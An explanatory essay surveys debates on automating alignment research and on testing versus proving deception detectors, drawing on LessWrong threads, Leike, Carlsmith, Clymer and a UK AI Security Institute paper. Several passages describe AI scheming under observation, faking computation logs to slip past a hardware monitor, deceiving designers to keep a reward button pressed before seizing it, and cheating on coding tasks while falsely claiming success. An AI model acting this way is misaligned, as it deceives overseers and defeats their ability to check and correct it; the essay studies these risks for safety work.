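# Using AI systems for AI safety research, and whether deception detectors need proof or can rely on tests

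## The question and the terms it uses

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, and the assistant deletes the test that fails. An alignment researcher would try to find out why it did that and how to train it not to. In automated alignment research, AI systems do a substantial part of this work, from running experiments to choosing methods. For example, a researcher might give an AI system the problem of the deleted test in the evening and have forty completed training runs and a written report by morning.

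Safety researchers increasingly hand over research work to AI systems. An AI's report might be wrong in a way nobody notices, or the AI might be deceiving its readers. One proposed safeguard is a deception detector, meaning any method that labels an AI system's output or internal state as deceptive or honest. People disagree over what would show that such a detector works. Some would trust experiments, some want a mathematical proof, and some think neither is enough by itself.

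### A lie detector that almost never misses

On 5 September 2014, Mark Friedenbach posted a thought experiment, *Deception detection machines*, on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. He asked readers to imagine a self-improving artificial general intelligence, at least as capable as a human, and a lie detector that works on it. The AI runs on a physical machine with limited inputs. People ask it questions, its answers pass through the detector, and a light turns red if the AI was intentionally deceptive in any way and green if not.

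The detector's miss rate, the share of deceptive cases that it labels honest, is 1 in 10^40. Its false-alarm rate, the share of honest cases that it labels deceptive, is effectively zero. (A smoke alarm that stays silent in one of every fifty fires has a miss rate of 2%, and if it goes off on three of every hundred evenings of ordinary cooking, its false-alarm rate is 3%.) No feasible number of tests could confirm a miss rate as low as 1 in 10^40, but Friedenbach asked readers to assume it and say what they would do with the detector.

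They were surprisingly reluctant to do much. One commenter thought it was probably safe to ask whether the AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, in under a year. Another asked whether the same approach would work for a nanofactory design, but nobody answered. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without trusting whoever wrote it, while a nanofactory design is only as safe as the engineers' understanding of what it would make.

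The most elaborate proposal was to have the AI write its own replacement, a program 10 KiB long, one bit at a time. For each bit, the commenter would ask whether their "coherent extrapolated volition" would prefer a 1 or a 0. The phrase comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and means, roughly, what a person would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The process would take 81,920 questions, with a chance below 10^-35 that even one lie gets past the detector. The commenter said they would not actually try it, for two reasons unrelated to the detector's miss rate. The AI might exploit a flaw in how the question defines a person's wishes, and it might manipulate the person reading its answers if it could show anything beyond a yes or a no.

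Other commenters questioned what counts as "deception". Friedenbach first defined a lie as any intentional deception, then edited his definition to include falsifying or omitting information. But every answer omits something. One commenter pointed out that translating an English book into French always adds or drops some meaning, and that translating an AI's internal representations into English would lose information too. Another suggested that the definition would have to depend on whether the AI knows its listener would consider the missing information vital. That is closer to ordinary usage, but it requires the detector to account for what the listener cares about as well as what the AI computed.

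Friedenbach, by contrast, defined deception as a false or incomplete description of the AI's own thought processes. If someone asks why the AI recommends an action, the detector's light stays green only if the answer contains the whole justification for choosing that action and rejecting the alternatives, the expected-utility calculation, the search strategy, the point at which the AI stopped looking for more options, and the cached computations it could draw on. A commenter objected that such a record would be so large that people would need another AI to interpret it. Friedenbach replied that the detector compresses the record to the AI's utility function (the numerical score that it tries to maximise) and its search settings, which a person can inspect.

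This helps less than it seems to, because a short summary leaves things out and somebody has to decide which omissions are harmless, which was the original problem. Access does not guarantee understanding either. One commenter noted that security researchers who audit a program's complete source code usually miss some of its bugs, even when the programmer hid nothing.

The last difficulty is that an AI can sincerely hold a mistaken or monstrous view. This remains a problem even if the record is complete and short enough to read. One commenter imagined an AI that wants people to build a certain molecule, which might be a medical nanobot or a highly virulent virus, and the person reading the log lacks the expertise to tell which. The AI's stated reason, that nanobots improve health, could be perfectly honest while its idea of health is badly wrong, and a deception detector would then find no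 deception.

### Accuracy, honesty and correctness

The molecule example is awkward because people who discuss AI-assisted research tend to slide between three claims:

- The detector is accurate: over many cases it seldom calls a lie honest or an honest answer a lie.
- This AI is not deceiving anyone now.
- The research that this AI has produced is correct.

Accuracy describes a detector's record over many cases, but the chance that a particular green light is wrong also depends on how often the AI lies. A more ordinary detector might miss 10% of lies and wrongly flag 1% of honest answers. If an AI lies in half of 1,000 answers, 50 of the 500 lies get a green light, as do 495 of the 500 honest answers. So 50 of the 545 green lights, about 9%, are wrong. If the AI lies only once in a hundred answers, the figure drops to about one in a thousand. Usually nobody knows how often the AI lies.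 Friedenbach's 10^-40 is so small that this hardly matters, so anyone who accepts his numbers can take a green light to mean that the AI is not deceiving them.

Even with an accurate deception detector, researchers cannot assume that an AI's results are correct. An honest AI might make a mistake in analyzing an experiment, fail to notice it, and report a wrong result that it believes. Good research doesn't show that an AI has good intentions either, since an AI with bad intentions might produce months of excellent work to win its users' trust.

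Honest mistakes of this sort often get past reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which human peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript. AI reviewers miss errors too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a benchmark of 100 errors planted in ten papers, every system missed the same seven errors, and all the systems struggled to spot omissions. A research group led by Chenhao Tan at the University of Chicago, using the same method, recovered 71.6% of its planted errors with its best configuration. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the benchmark did not count false alarms. Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a panel of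 nine AI judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. A lie detector would not catch any of these failures, because a reviewer who overlooks a mistake isn't lying.

An undetected systematic error is a mistake that recurs across a body of research and that both human and AI reviewers miss. For example, if a kitchen's only scale reads 20 grams heavy, every portion weighed on it will be wrong, and a cook who checks the portions on the same scale won't notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives two reasons to expect such errors in research by AI systems. If developers train an AI on human judgements that are consistently wrong in some way, it will repeat the mistake, and the people reviewing its work are unlikely to catch it. Training on human approval also rewards research that looks right to the judges, and on hard questions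 such research may be wrong. The paper argues that these errors could happen but does not count them, and it concedes that many are still relatively easy to catch. Its argument is strongest for conceptual research, which people judge mainly by reasoning because neither experiment nor proof settles it. Much of the argument under Friedenbach's post was conceptual in this sense, as is the question of whether keeping quiet about a surprise party counts as deceiving the guest of honour.

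### Which falsehoods count

Strategic deception means causing a false belief on purpose. A used-car seller deceives strategically if he knows the gearbox is failing and tells the buyer it is sound. If he had misread the service history and believed what he said, the same statement would be an error. If he were an actor playing a crooked salesman, it would be role-play, like the denials of a chatbot cast as the murderer in a mystery game. Some statements are reflexive repetition, as when people say "fine, thanks" without considering how they are. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could learn to answer "No" to the question "Are you misaligned?" just as automatically.

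Definitions in the field do not always separate deception from honest mistakes. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, has a wiki entry on detecting deception that covers AIs "being dishonest or providing false information", and the second part includes honest mistakes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Google researchers Lewis Smith and Bilal Chughtai are stricter. They single out strategic deception because it drives the most serious risk scenarios. Testing whether a detector will work in those scenarios requires clear examples of strategic deception, which are hard to label with confidence.

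The cases differ in purpose, and an AI's purpose can't be observed directly. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways language models mislead people, recommends that evaluators vary the incentives and the oversight and compare the results. If a model makes a false statement only when it has an incentive to and nobody seems to be checking, the statement is hard to attribute to a gap in the model's knowledge. The paper still lists omission as a research priority, including how to define it formally, twelve years after the LessWrong commenters got stuck on it.

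Scheming is behaving well under observation in order to pursue hidden goals later. A new employee is scheming if he follows every rule during his probation so that he will be given the keys to the stockroom, which he plans to steal from. He may not tell any lies until the theft. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes scheming easier but can occur without it. Most restaurant staff who recognise the health inspector, for example, simply wash their hands more carefully that day.

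### Looking from outside and from inside

A black-box detector uses only a system's inputs and outputs, while a white-box detector also uses its internal computations. EleutherAI, a research group, used both kinds in Aletheia's Quest, an AI lie detection contest, against 18 other teams.

*The Road To Honest AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the white-box idea with a toy model made of layers of circles that change colour as it works. A researcher asks the model who the President of the United States is, first telling it to answer truthfully and then telling it to lie. If the top circles in the first and third layers are always white for the truths and green for the lies, those circles can serve as a makeshift lie detector. A real model has long lists of numbers instead of circles, and researchers look for a pattern in them that goes with lying.

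Friedenbach's machine was also a white-box detector, but a more ambitious one. A protected hardware layer would monitor the AI as it ran, extract its goals from the logs, and compare the amount of computation recorded there with the reading on the electricity meter. Plotting takes computation, so a plot would show up as unexplained power use. A commenter pointed out a possible gap: the AI could solve the legitimate problem efficiently, submit a fake log of an inefficient solution, and use the difference for scheming. Friedenbach replied that faking a log takes at least as much work as the log records, but they did not settle the question.

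*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the Deception Team at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, defines lie detection as classifying whether a statement is a lie "for the model in question". Under this definition, a lie detector of either type has a narrower task than a fact-checker, because it would not flag a false statement that the model believes.

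### What the trust rests on

Testing is one of the two main ways to gather evidence about a detector. It means running the detector on chosen cases and comparing its outputs with the ground truth, which is the correct label for each case. For example, a landlord can test a smoke alarm by holding a smouldering match under it, where the ground truth is that there is smoke. If a sofa later catches fire, that is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which people test something and those on which they use it.

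Formal verification produces a machine-checkable proof that a system, as mathematically described, meets a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of the property to be proved. For the traffic lights at a crossroads, the specification might be that the two roads never have green at the same time. The proof would then cover every possible sequence of timer signals and button presses. The wording of the specification matters, because lights that stay red forever would also meet this one.

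FAR.AI's Deception Team describes a danger that a reliable deception detector could help prevent. An AI system develops goals that its developers did not intend and hides them. It deceives the developers during testing, so they miss the problem. Once deployed, it does harm, for instance by poisoning the training data of later models. A reliable detector would expose the deception before deployment, provided the tests are otherwise thorough. The team sees other routes to safety, such as testing every high-risk situation the AI might face, or restricting it so tightly that it could not do large-scale harm even if it were hostile, but thinks these would be very hard to carry out.

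The same reasoning applies to an AI that does alignment research. People don't need to trust it if they can check its results directly, as they can check a mathematical proof. Otherwise, they have to rely partly on its good behaviour in tests. Those tests mean little if the AI was deceiving the testers. The detector is meant to rule that out, but people also need evidence that the detector works. Some of that evidence may eventually come from AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that research agents will at some point produce their own measures of alignment, with flaws that are harder to spot than those in measures designed by people.

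## Arguments for and against letting AI systems do safety research

Much alignment research is harder to check than a mathematical proof. The arguments about handing it to AI systems mostly concern how much of it people can judge for themselves and what they should do about the rest.

### Leike's minimal system

In March 2022, Jan Leike, in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, a blog he wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In business, the phrase means the simplest version of a product that is any use to customers, such as a food van run by someone who hopes to open a restaurant. His version is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. The argument goes roughly like this:

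1. A complete solution to the alignment problem may be beyond what people can find unaided.
2. An AI system no better than the best human experts would still help a great deal, because it works faster and can try many things in parallel.
3. People find it easier to recognise a good alignment idea than to come up with one.
4. So people can build such a system, keep the good part of its output, and use that to align its more capable successors.

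Leike thought that a shortage of talented people was holding the field back, and that automation would let organisations produce alignment research by spending money on computing. He thought the system wouldn't need to be perfectly aligned. It could work without access to the open internet, and it wouldn't have to reveal everything it knew as long as it was sometimes helpful. OpenAI later built a team around the idea. The podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) describes the plan, which was to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all in four years.

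The argument depends most on the third premise, which Leike repeated in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as one of his reasons for optimism. The premise is clearly true of some tasks, such as a sudoku that takes an hour to solve and a minute to check. It is less clearly true of a plan for a city's flood defences, which may have a flaw that no reviewer notices before a flood.

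Leike replies that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with an AI's help, they won't recognise one written by a human either. But human and AI proposals may be wrong in different ways. A commenter on Leike's original post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, objected that optimising for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer creates an incentive problem, which the proposal seemed to ignore.

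The problem gets worse as the number of ideas grows. Leike asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and the best of 1,000,000. Suppose, as an invented rate, that one idea in 10,000 is wrong but so persuasive that reviewers rank it above every sound one. A batch of 100 ideas would probably contain none of these, but a batch of 1,000,000 would contain about 100, and the reviewers would pick one of them.

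Leike also worried that a system that speeds up alignment research could easily speed up ordinary machine learning research more, since much of the daily work is similar. He answered that companies will probably automate machine learning research anyway, in which case the minimal system wouldn't change the overall pace of AI progress.

### Checking the work and checking the worker

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives the most detailed case for automation. He proposes aiming for AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that this is a better target than an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the AI researcher, and the AI researcher might be possible to build even if the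 superintelligence isn't.

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation of research, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. People usually combine the two. In his example, a police investigator believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing a story that good. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if Bob were a superintelligence.

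A deception detector provides evidence about how an AI does its research. If it showed that the AI was sincerely trying to do good research, people would have some reason to rely on work they couldn't fully assess.

How far people can get with the output alone depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith sorts it by the methods available for judging it:

- In empirical research, experiments can contradict a bad idea. For example, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Anyone with access to the models can repeat the experiment or test a rival explanation.
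- In formal research, people can check the mathematics, with or without a computer.
- In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Examples are proposing a safety strategy that nobody can test yet, or working out which dangers to plan for.

Carlsmith categorizes research by how it can be checked, not by how much thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

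He thinks people have a good record of judging empirical and formal work but a weak one of judging conceptual work. Philosophers and political theorists, for example, have disagreed about many of the same questions for centuries. He therefore suggests automating empirical and formal research first and using large amounts of it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

Some of the experiments he has in mind would test whether AI can help people judge work that is beyond them. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the AI to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed the mistakes at first can find them with an AI's help. Other experiments would test how an AI's behaviour carries over to harder problems. If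 people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. The result gives them some evidence about how it would do on level 3, unless the AI is deliberately misleading them.

Using AI research to decide whether to trust AI research may sound circular. Carlsmith answers that people could check the early work, and that building an AI that can do conceptual research may not take much new conceptual research, just as building an AI physicist may not take much new physics. He is only cautiously optimistic about this. Even the argument that the AI researcher is safe would be partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk.

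It is also unclear how much AI assistance can improve people's ability to judge research. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average crowd workers could assess new research in string theory, even if AIs divided the question into small parts and debated it in front of them. He replies that the plan only requires people to judge work at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier than judging superhuman work. But mistakes may do more harm in safety research than elsewhere. If an AI's flawed work ruins an ordinary training run, the developers can try again, but they might not get a second chance if the case for deploying a dangerous system is flawed.

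All of this gets harder if the AI is scheming. A reviewer who is good at catching an employee's honest bugs may miss the ones he has hidden on purpose. A schemer might also hold back good research that it could have done, and no reviewer can find fault with work that doesn't exist. Carlsmith sees three ways through:

- The first AIs able to do the research might not be schemers. In April 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and he expected the first capable AI researchers to resemble them if they arrived soon.
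- They might tend towards scheming, but developers might be able to detect or prevent it.
- Developers might get useful work out of schemers by closing off their chances to do harm and accepting only research that they can check very thoroughly.

Carlsmith calls the last option scary and would want to use it only briefly, to find a way of ruling out scheming. It works best for empirical and formal research, since the developers would have to rely on the output alone. For conceptual research they need good evidence about the AI itself, so a deception detector is most useful there, but that is also where they are least able to check its verdict against the work.

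### Too weak to help, too strong to trust

An older argument holds that AI can't do safety research until people have already done it themselves. A commenter on Rob Bensinger's LessWrong essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) argued that people can safely ask an AI of low intelligence how to make AI friendly to humans, but it may not be smart enough to find the right answer. A highly intelligent AI would be more useful but also more dangerous, because nobody has yet worked out how to make it friendly.

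Whether this rules out automation depends on whether AI becomes able to do useful safety research before it becomes able to do catastrophic harm. If it does, there is a period in which AI can help but cannot yet take over. Another commenter in the same discussion thought the danger comes first, because it takes much more intelligence to make oneself safe than to do harm. His example was the doctors in Molière's plays, who prescribe bloodletting with the best of intentions.

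Carlsmith expects AIs capable of escaping human control to also be capable of expert alignment research. An AI that took over would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself, to keep its successors loyal to its goals. If he is right, somebody will probably have a capable AI researcher for at least a while before humans lose control. It would still be unclear how long that period would last and whether the AI would cooperate.

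A third commenter suggested essentially the same plan as Leike's nine years earlier, which was to use an AI that only roughly cares about its users' intentions, prevent it from improving itself too quickly, and have it work on how to control such AIs better. The dilemma also treats trust as all or nothing, whereas Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers deferring to AIs fully on some tasks while restricting or overseeing them on others. For example, a company might let an AI choose which experiments to run but not decide whether to release its successor.

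Even so, good behaviour from a weak AI may be poor evidence about how a strong one will behave. One comment under *The genie knows, but doesn't care* describes an AI whose designers press a reward button whenever it behaves morally. While the AI can't outwit them, the training seems to work. As it becomes more capable, it has a reason to tell them that the training has made it moral, so that they keep pressing the button. It passes every test until it no longer needs the designers, and then it turns all available matter into machinery for pressing the button.

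Honesty wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Another commenter imagined an AI near the top of the human range of ability, with no intention of deceiving anyone. When its makers ask how to make it friendlier, it replies that it doesn't know what they mean, because they haven't worked out what "friendlier" means themselves.

### Clymer's small steps

Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) argues that safety researchers should focus on safely replacing themselves with AI agents. The agents would have to be more capable and more trustworthy than the humans they replace, who also leak secrets and make mistakes. Clymer expected trustworthiness to be harder to establish than capability.

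Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a question about where the better judgement would come from. He imagined that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, wanted an AI that would tell it if its expectation of human-level AI around 2050 was groundless. The organisation may train the AI only on material it has produced itself. Whenever it holds an essay contest for criticism of its views, its judges give the prize to somebody who says that the risk is even smaller than they had thought. An AI trained on those judgements will learn to write reassuring essays. (Other commenters complained that 2050 was only the middle of a wide range of estimates, but the thought experiment would work with any mistaken belief.)

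In general, if people can tell whether a problem has been solved, they can train an AI to solve it. Yudkowsky objects that people can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, so training on their approval produces an AI that exploits their mistakes. This objection doesn't apply to research that people can check by experiment, which is why Carlsmith would start with that kind. It is much harder to answer for conceptual research.

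Clymer agreed that training models to tell people what they want to hear would fail. He proposed instead to imitate a good thinker and gradually extend the thinking time. First, people would build an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky working for three months. That AI would build a simulation of him working for six months, which would build one for twelve months, and so on until the simulated work covered decades. No simulation would have to make a big leap, and each would check that its successor wasn't faking. Several copies of the three-month version might together check a six-month version.

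Commenters criticised almost every part of this scheme. One pointed out that some thinking has to happen in order, so the work can't always be divided. Ten people who have each read a tenth of a detective novel may not be able to name the murderer, even if they can exchange short notes. The same commenter said that Ought, a research organisation, had tried roughly this kind of division of labour years earlier and that it "did not work at all", but gave no figures. Clymer, who had chosen the scheme because it was easy to discuss, conceded that it was probably far from the best one.

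Small errors might also accumulate. Seven doublings turn three months into 32 years. If each handover had an independent 1% chance of losing the original's good intentions (an invented figure), the chance of getting through all seven would be about 93%. At 10% per handover, it would be about 48%. Clymer answered that the errors might not accumulate. He compared alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push. In the same way, the simulations would notice and repair each other's small faults. A large enough push would still knock the ball out. He said he didn't know whether the analogy was right.

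Scheming is worse than gradual drift because it can be present from the start. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train an AI to simulate him without it becoming dangerous. If the first simulation is a schemer, it has no reason to build an honest successor. Clymer replied that preventing this in the early simulations was most of the work left for humans, and he hoped that white-box lie detection would help. Another commenter asked what people would do when they caught an AI scheming, since training it not to show scheming thoughts might only teach it to hide them. Experiments could partly settle whether a detector is useful for training models or only for choosing between them.

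Under further questioning, Clymer said he actually expected people to train AIs mostly on tasks with known answers, then give them some extra training on tasks that are hard to check. A commenter observed that this leaves Yudkowsky's question open, because it doesn't explain why good performance on checkable tasks would carry over to uncheckable ones. Clymer's best answer was that people don't need to grade an AI's conclusions if they can judge how it changes its mind. He argued that if an AI responds to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do, and isn't secretly misaligned, it should get about as far as they would after thinking for a long time.

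That answers the essay contest, since its judges were grading conclusions. But the judges would also need to recognise a reasonable response to evidence even when they disliked the conclusion.

### How honest research could give a wrong answer

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, argues that safety research done by AI systems could convince everyone that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AI systems is scheming.

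The paper describes a series of increasingly capable agents. Agent 0, which isn't scheming, works with human researchers to study Agent 1. If the evidence looks good enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which then helps to study Agent 2, and so on. At each stage the researchers produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. An agent might sabotage an assessment, or the researchers might find no way to align the next agent and know that they had failed. The paper sets both cases aside and focuses on mistakes that nobody notices.

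It first argues that developers can't test a powerful AI by putting it in a position to cause a catastrophe and watching what it does. Instead they run honesty tests, study models deliberately trained to misbehave, or look for warning signs in the AI's internal computations. Somebody then has to judge from the results how the AI would behave if it could cause a catastrophe.

The paper calls that judgement a "fuzzy" task, meaning one without clear criteria for success. Writing code for an experiment is "crisp" by comparison, because people can usually tell whether the code works. People can still train an AI to do a fuzzy task if their own judgement is reliable. For example, they recognise pictures of buses reliably, even though it's hard to say exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is consistently wrong, which the paper calls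 hard to supervise.

Physicists made a similar mistake in the nineteenth century, when they widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They were able to correct the mistake because they kept testing their ideas against the world. In alignment, researchers might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after a misaligned AI has been deployed.

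This challenges Carlsmith's plan as well as Leike's. Carlsmith would begin with empirical work because people can check it, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that tasks that seem well defined involve many judgement calls. An AI that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create, and how to interpret ambiguous responses. A reviewer can confirm that the code ran correctly without noticing that it tested the wrong thing.

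Human research has the same weakness, but the paper gives several reasons to think that automation makes it worse. One is the pressure to please human judges. Another is that AIs may make mistakes no human would think to look for. For example, a research agent might save a secret test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. AIs also produce so much work that reviewers may have to rush, and the AIs' arguments may eventually become too unfamiliar for people to follow.

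The paper cites developers' reports as evidence that current models already go wrong on hard tasks. In those reports, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29%. The testers could easily recognise these failures because they already knew the tasks had no honest solution.

### Ten reviews and one blind spot

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers that each provide some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks very small. But if they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, an error in that theory may undermine all ten.

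For example, suppose there is a 10% chance, before any reviews, that a new AI is scheming. Ten reviewers examine it. Each has a 20% chance of missing a scheming AI, and none ever flags an AI that isn't scheming. All ten say the AI is fine.

If each of ten reviews has a 20% chance of missing a scheming AI, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. After ten favourable reviews, the chance that the AI is scheming is about one in 88 million.

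Now suppose that the reviewers share a blind spot. One scheming AI in ten uses a method that none of them can see, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the others. Each reviewer still misses 20% of scheming AIs, but the chance that all of them miss a scheming AI can't fall below 10%, however many reviewers there are.

| Favourable reviews | Chance of scheming if errors are independent | Chance of scheming with a shared blind spot |
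|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 88 million | 1.1% |

With the blind spot, the last seven reviews barely reduce the risk. Someone who assumed the reviews were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly a million, even though every reviewer had reported a correct miss rate. Adding one reviewer with the same 20% miss rate but without the blind spot would reduce the risk from 1.1% to about 0.2%, which a thousand more reviewers with the blind spot couldn't do.

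Similarly, ten deception detectors built on one idea about what lying looks like inside a model may offer little more protection than one or two. Human reviewers can also share blind spots, but AI reviewers may have more in common, including their training data and sometimes all of their internal workings.

Comparing reviews in pairs may not reveal that their errors are connected. For example, if you toss two coins and bet that the first lands heads, that the second lands heads, and that the two match, knowing the result of one bet doesn't help you predict either of the others, yet you can never lose all three. Errors can also become connected suddenly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes an agent that learns to manipulate its own training, so that every study that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

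Relying on fewer studies would make their shared assumptions easier to examine, but someone has to choose those studies. If an AI picks the ten most important papers out of ten thousand, the assessment depends on the AI's judgement about what is important.

### The proposed remedies

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers two main ways to train AIs for work that people are bad at judging. The first is to train them on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, developers who want an AI to design good honesty tests might train it to predict the results of existing ones. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the AI may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. The developers can't easily check whether it has learned more than that, because they would need to be able to recognize a good honesty test.

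The alternative is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work that would otherwise be too hard for them. Two AIs might debate whether a study is sound until they reach one narrow point of disagreement, and a person would then only have to settle that point. The paper raises two doubts about this approach. The narrow point may itself need difficult judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to the next agent. Existing methods also assume that people can combine the small answers by simple logic, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another.

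Safety engineers have a partial remedy for the second problem. They map which pieces of evidence depend on each other in a Bayesian belief network, then use it to calculate the combined risk. This would have corrected the ten reviews above if the engineers had known about the blind spot, but the network can't include a connection that nobody has thought of.

The paper also suggests having AIs periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could examine carefully. Developers would score these studies by how well another AI could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. People would have less to read, but this wouldn't necessarily remove mistakes that the original studies share. If a thousand studies reach the same wrong conclusion, the condensed version will get a high score for reproducing it.

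### Hidden premises and missing numbers

Arguments like these can reveal a possible failure before it happens. For example, we can see without an experiment that ten reviewers who share a blind spot may be little better than two. Such arguments can also expose unstated assumptions in a plan. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter summarised Leike's claim as saying that researchers need only align fairly narrow AIs that are slightly better than humans at alignment research, perhaps without any conceptual progress. The commenter then said the claim might depend on whether AIs can do such research without containing something like an agent with its own goals, and on whether developers will build more dangerous systems before the minimal one has had time to do much work.

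Carlsmith identifies a similar premise on the pessimistic side: some people believe that any AI capable of serious science will be a schemer by default, because it will start to reflect on what it really wants. If so, developers would have to detect or prevent the scheming, or accept only work that they can check very thoroughly. He notes that the belief implies strong predictions about what people will be able to do with AIs that aren't scheming, so evidence against it could be fairly easy to see.

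But argument alone can't determine the actual risk. In the example of the ten reviews, the risk depended almost entirely on the size of the blind spot, which was an invented figure. If one scheming AI in a thousand could escape all the reviewers, instead of one in ten, the final risk would be about one in 9,000. Leike's plan might be reasonable at that level of risk and reckless at the higher one.

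*Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes several studies that could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers could give an AI the notes and code from a finished project it has never seen and compare its progress with that of the original team. They could have non-experts, with and without AI help, judge work that experts can grade. They could also have one team tell an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own AI assistants, tries to find them. In all these studies, somebody already knows the right answer, so people would still have to judge how far the results apply to questions nobody has answered.

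## The dispute over testing a deception detector or proving that it works

Nobody has an answer key for the thoughts of an advanced AI, as a researcher does for errors they planted in a set of papers. Some people therefore want a mathematical proof that the AI is safe before they will trust it. Others think a deception detector is like any other machine, and that building one is the way to find out whether it works. The two camps argued about this between 2012 and 2019, mostly in comments on LessWrong.

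### What Yudkowsky wanted to prove

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on AI safety. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and shows it to the driver, who is free to ignore it. He suggested that a far more capable AI could work the same way, making plans and leaving people to decide what to do with them.

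Yudkowsky replied that this sounds safe only when stated in English. "Explain the plan to the user" has to be turned into mathematics, and the obvious ways to do that fail. If the AI's score depends on how good the outcome is for the user, it may tell him something false because believing it will lead him to a good outcome, as a doctor might falsely tell a reluctant patient that a drug has no side effects. If the score depends on how accurate the user's expectations are, the AI may make a gloomy prediction that comes true only because he believes it.

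Karnofsky also thought that proof wouldn't help much. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if experts had proved an AI safe and checked the proof. Yudkowsky answered that he had never claimed a proof would guarantee safety. He wanted to prove only that an AI that rewrites its own code will keep the same goals from one version to the next. He wrote that the AI "might work" with that proof, but that with no proofs at all "doom is guaranteed".

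A proof that an AI will keep its goals through every revision would prevent unpredictable changes to them, but it would also preserve any mistake in the original goals. Yudkowsky accepted this. He said that safety depends mostly on proving the right thing, and that most goals that look plausible at first would be fatal even if the AI kept them perfectly. Likewise, a proof that a deception detector catches every false statement would not help against an AI that misleads people by leaving things out.

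The second half of his claim, that doom is certain without proofs, needs much more support. His best example was AIXI, an idealised AI that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in equations and that no real computer can run. According to Yudkowsky, people who read the equations could see that AIXI would seize control of its own reward button and kill its users, and Hutter came to agree after some discussion. The example shows that mathematics can reveal a fatal flaw in a machine that nobody could test, but not that every machine designed without a proof has such a flaw.

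### The case for building one

When the institute opened a new forum for its mostly mathematical research, an engineer complained that it was neglecting practical work. He asked for experimental setups for safely running an AI presumed to be hostile. He also wanted traps and tests for measuring how dangerous an AI is, and research on AIs that lack the social skills to manipulate their operators. Above all, he wanted tools with no goals of their own, whose internal processes people would audit in real time to detect any deception.

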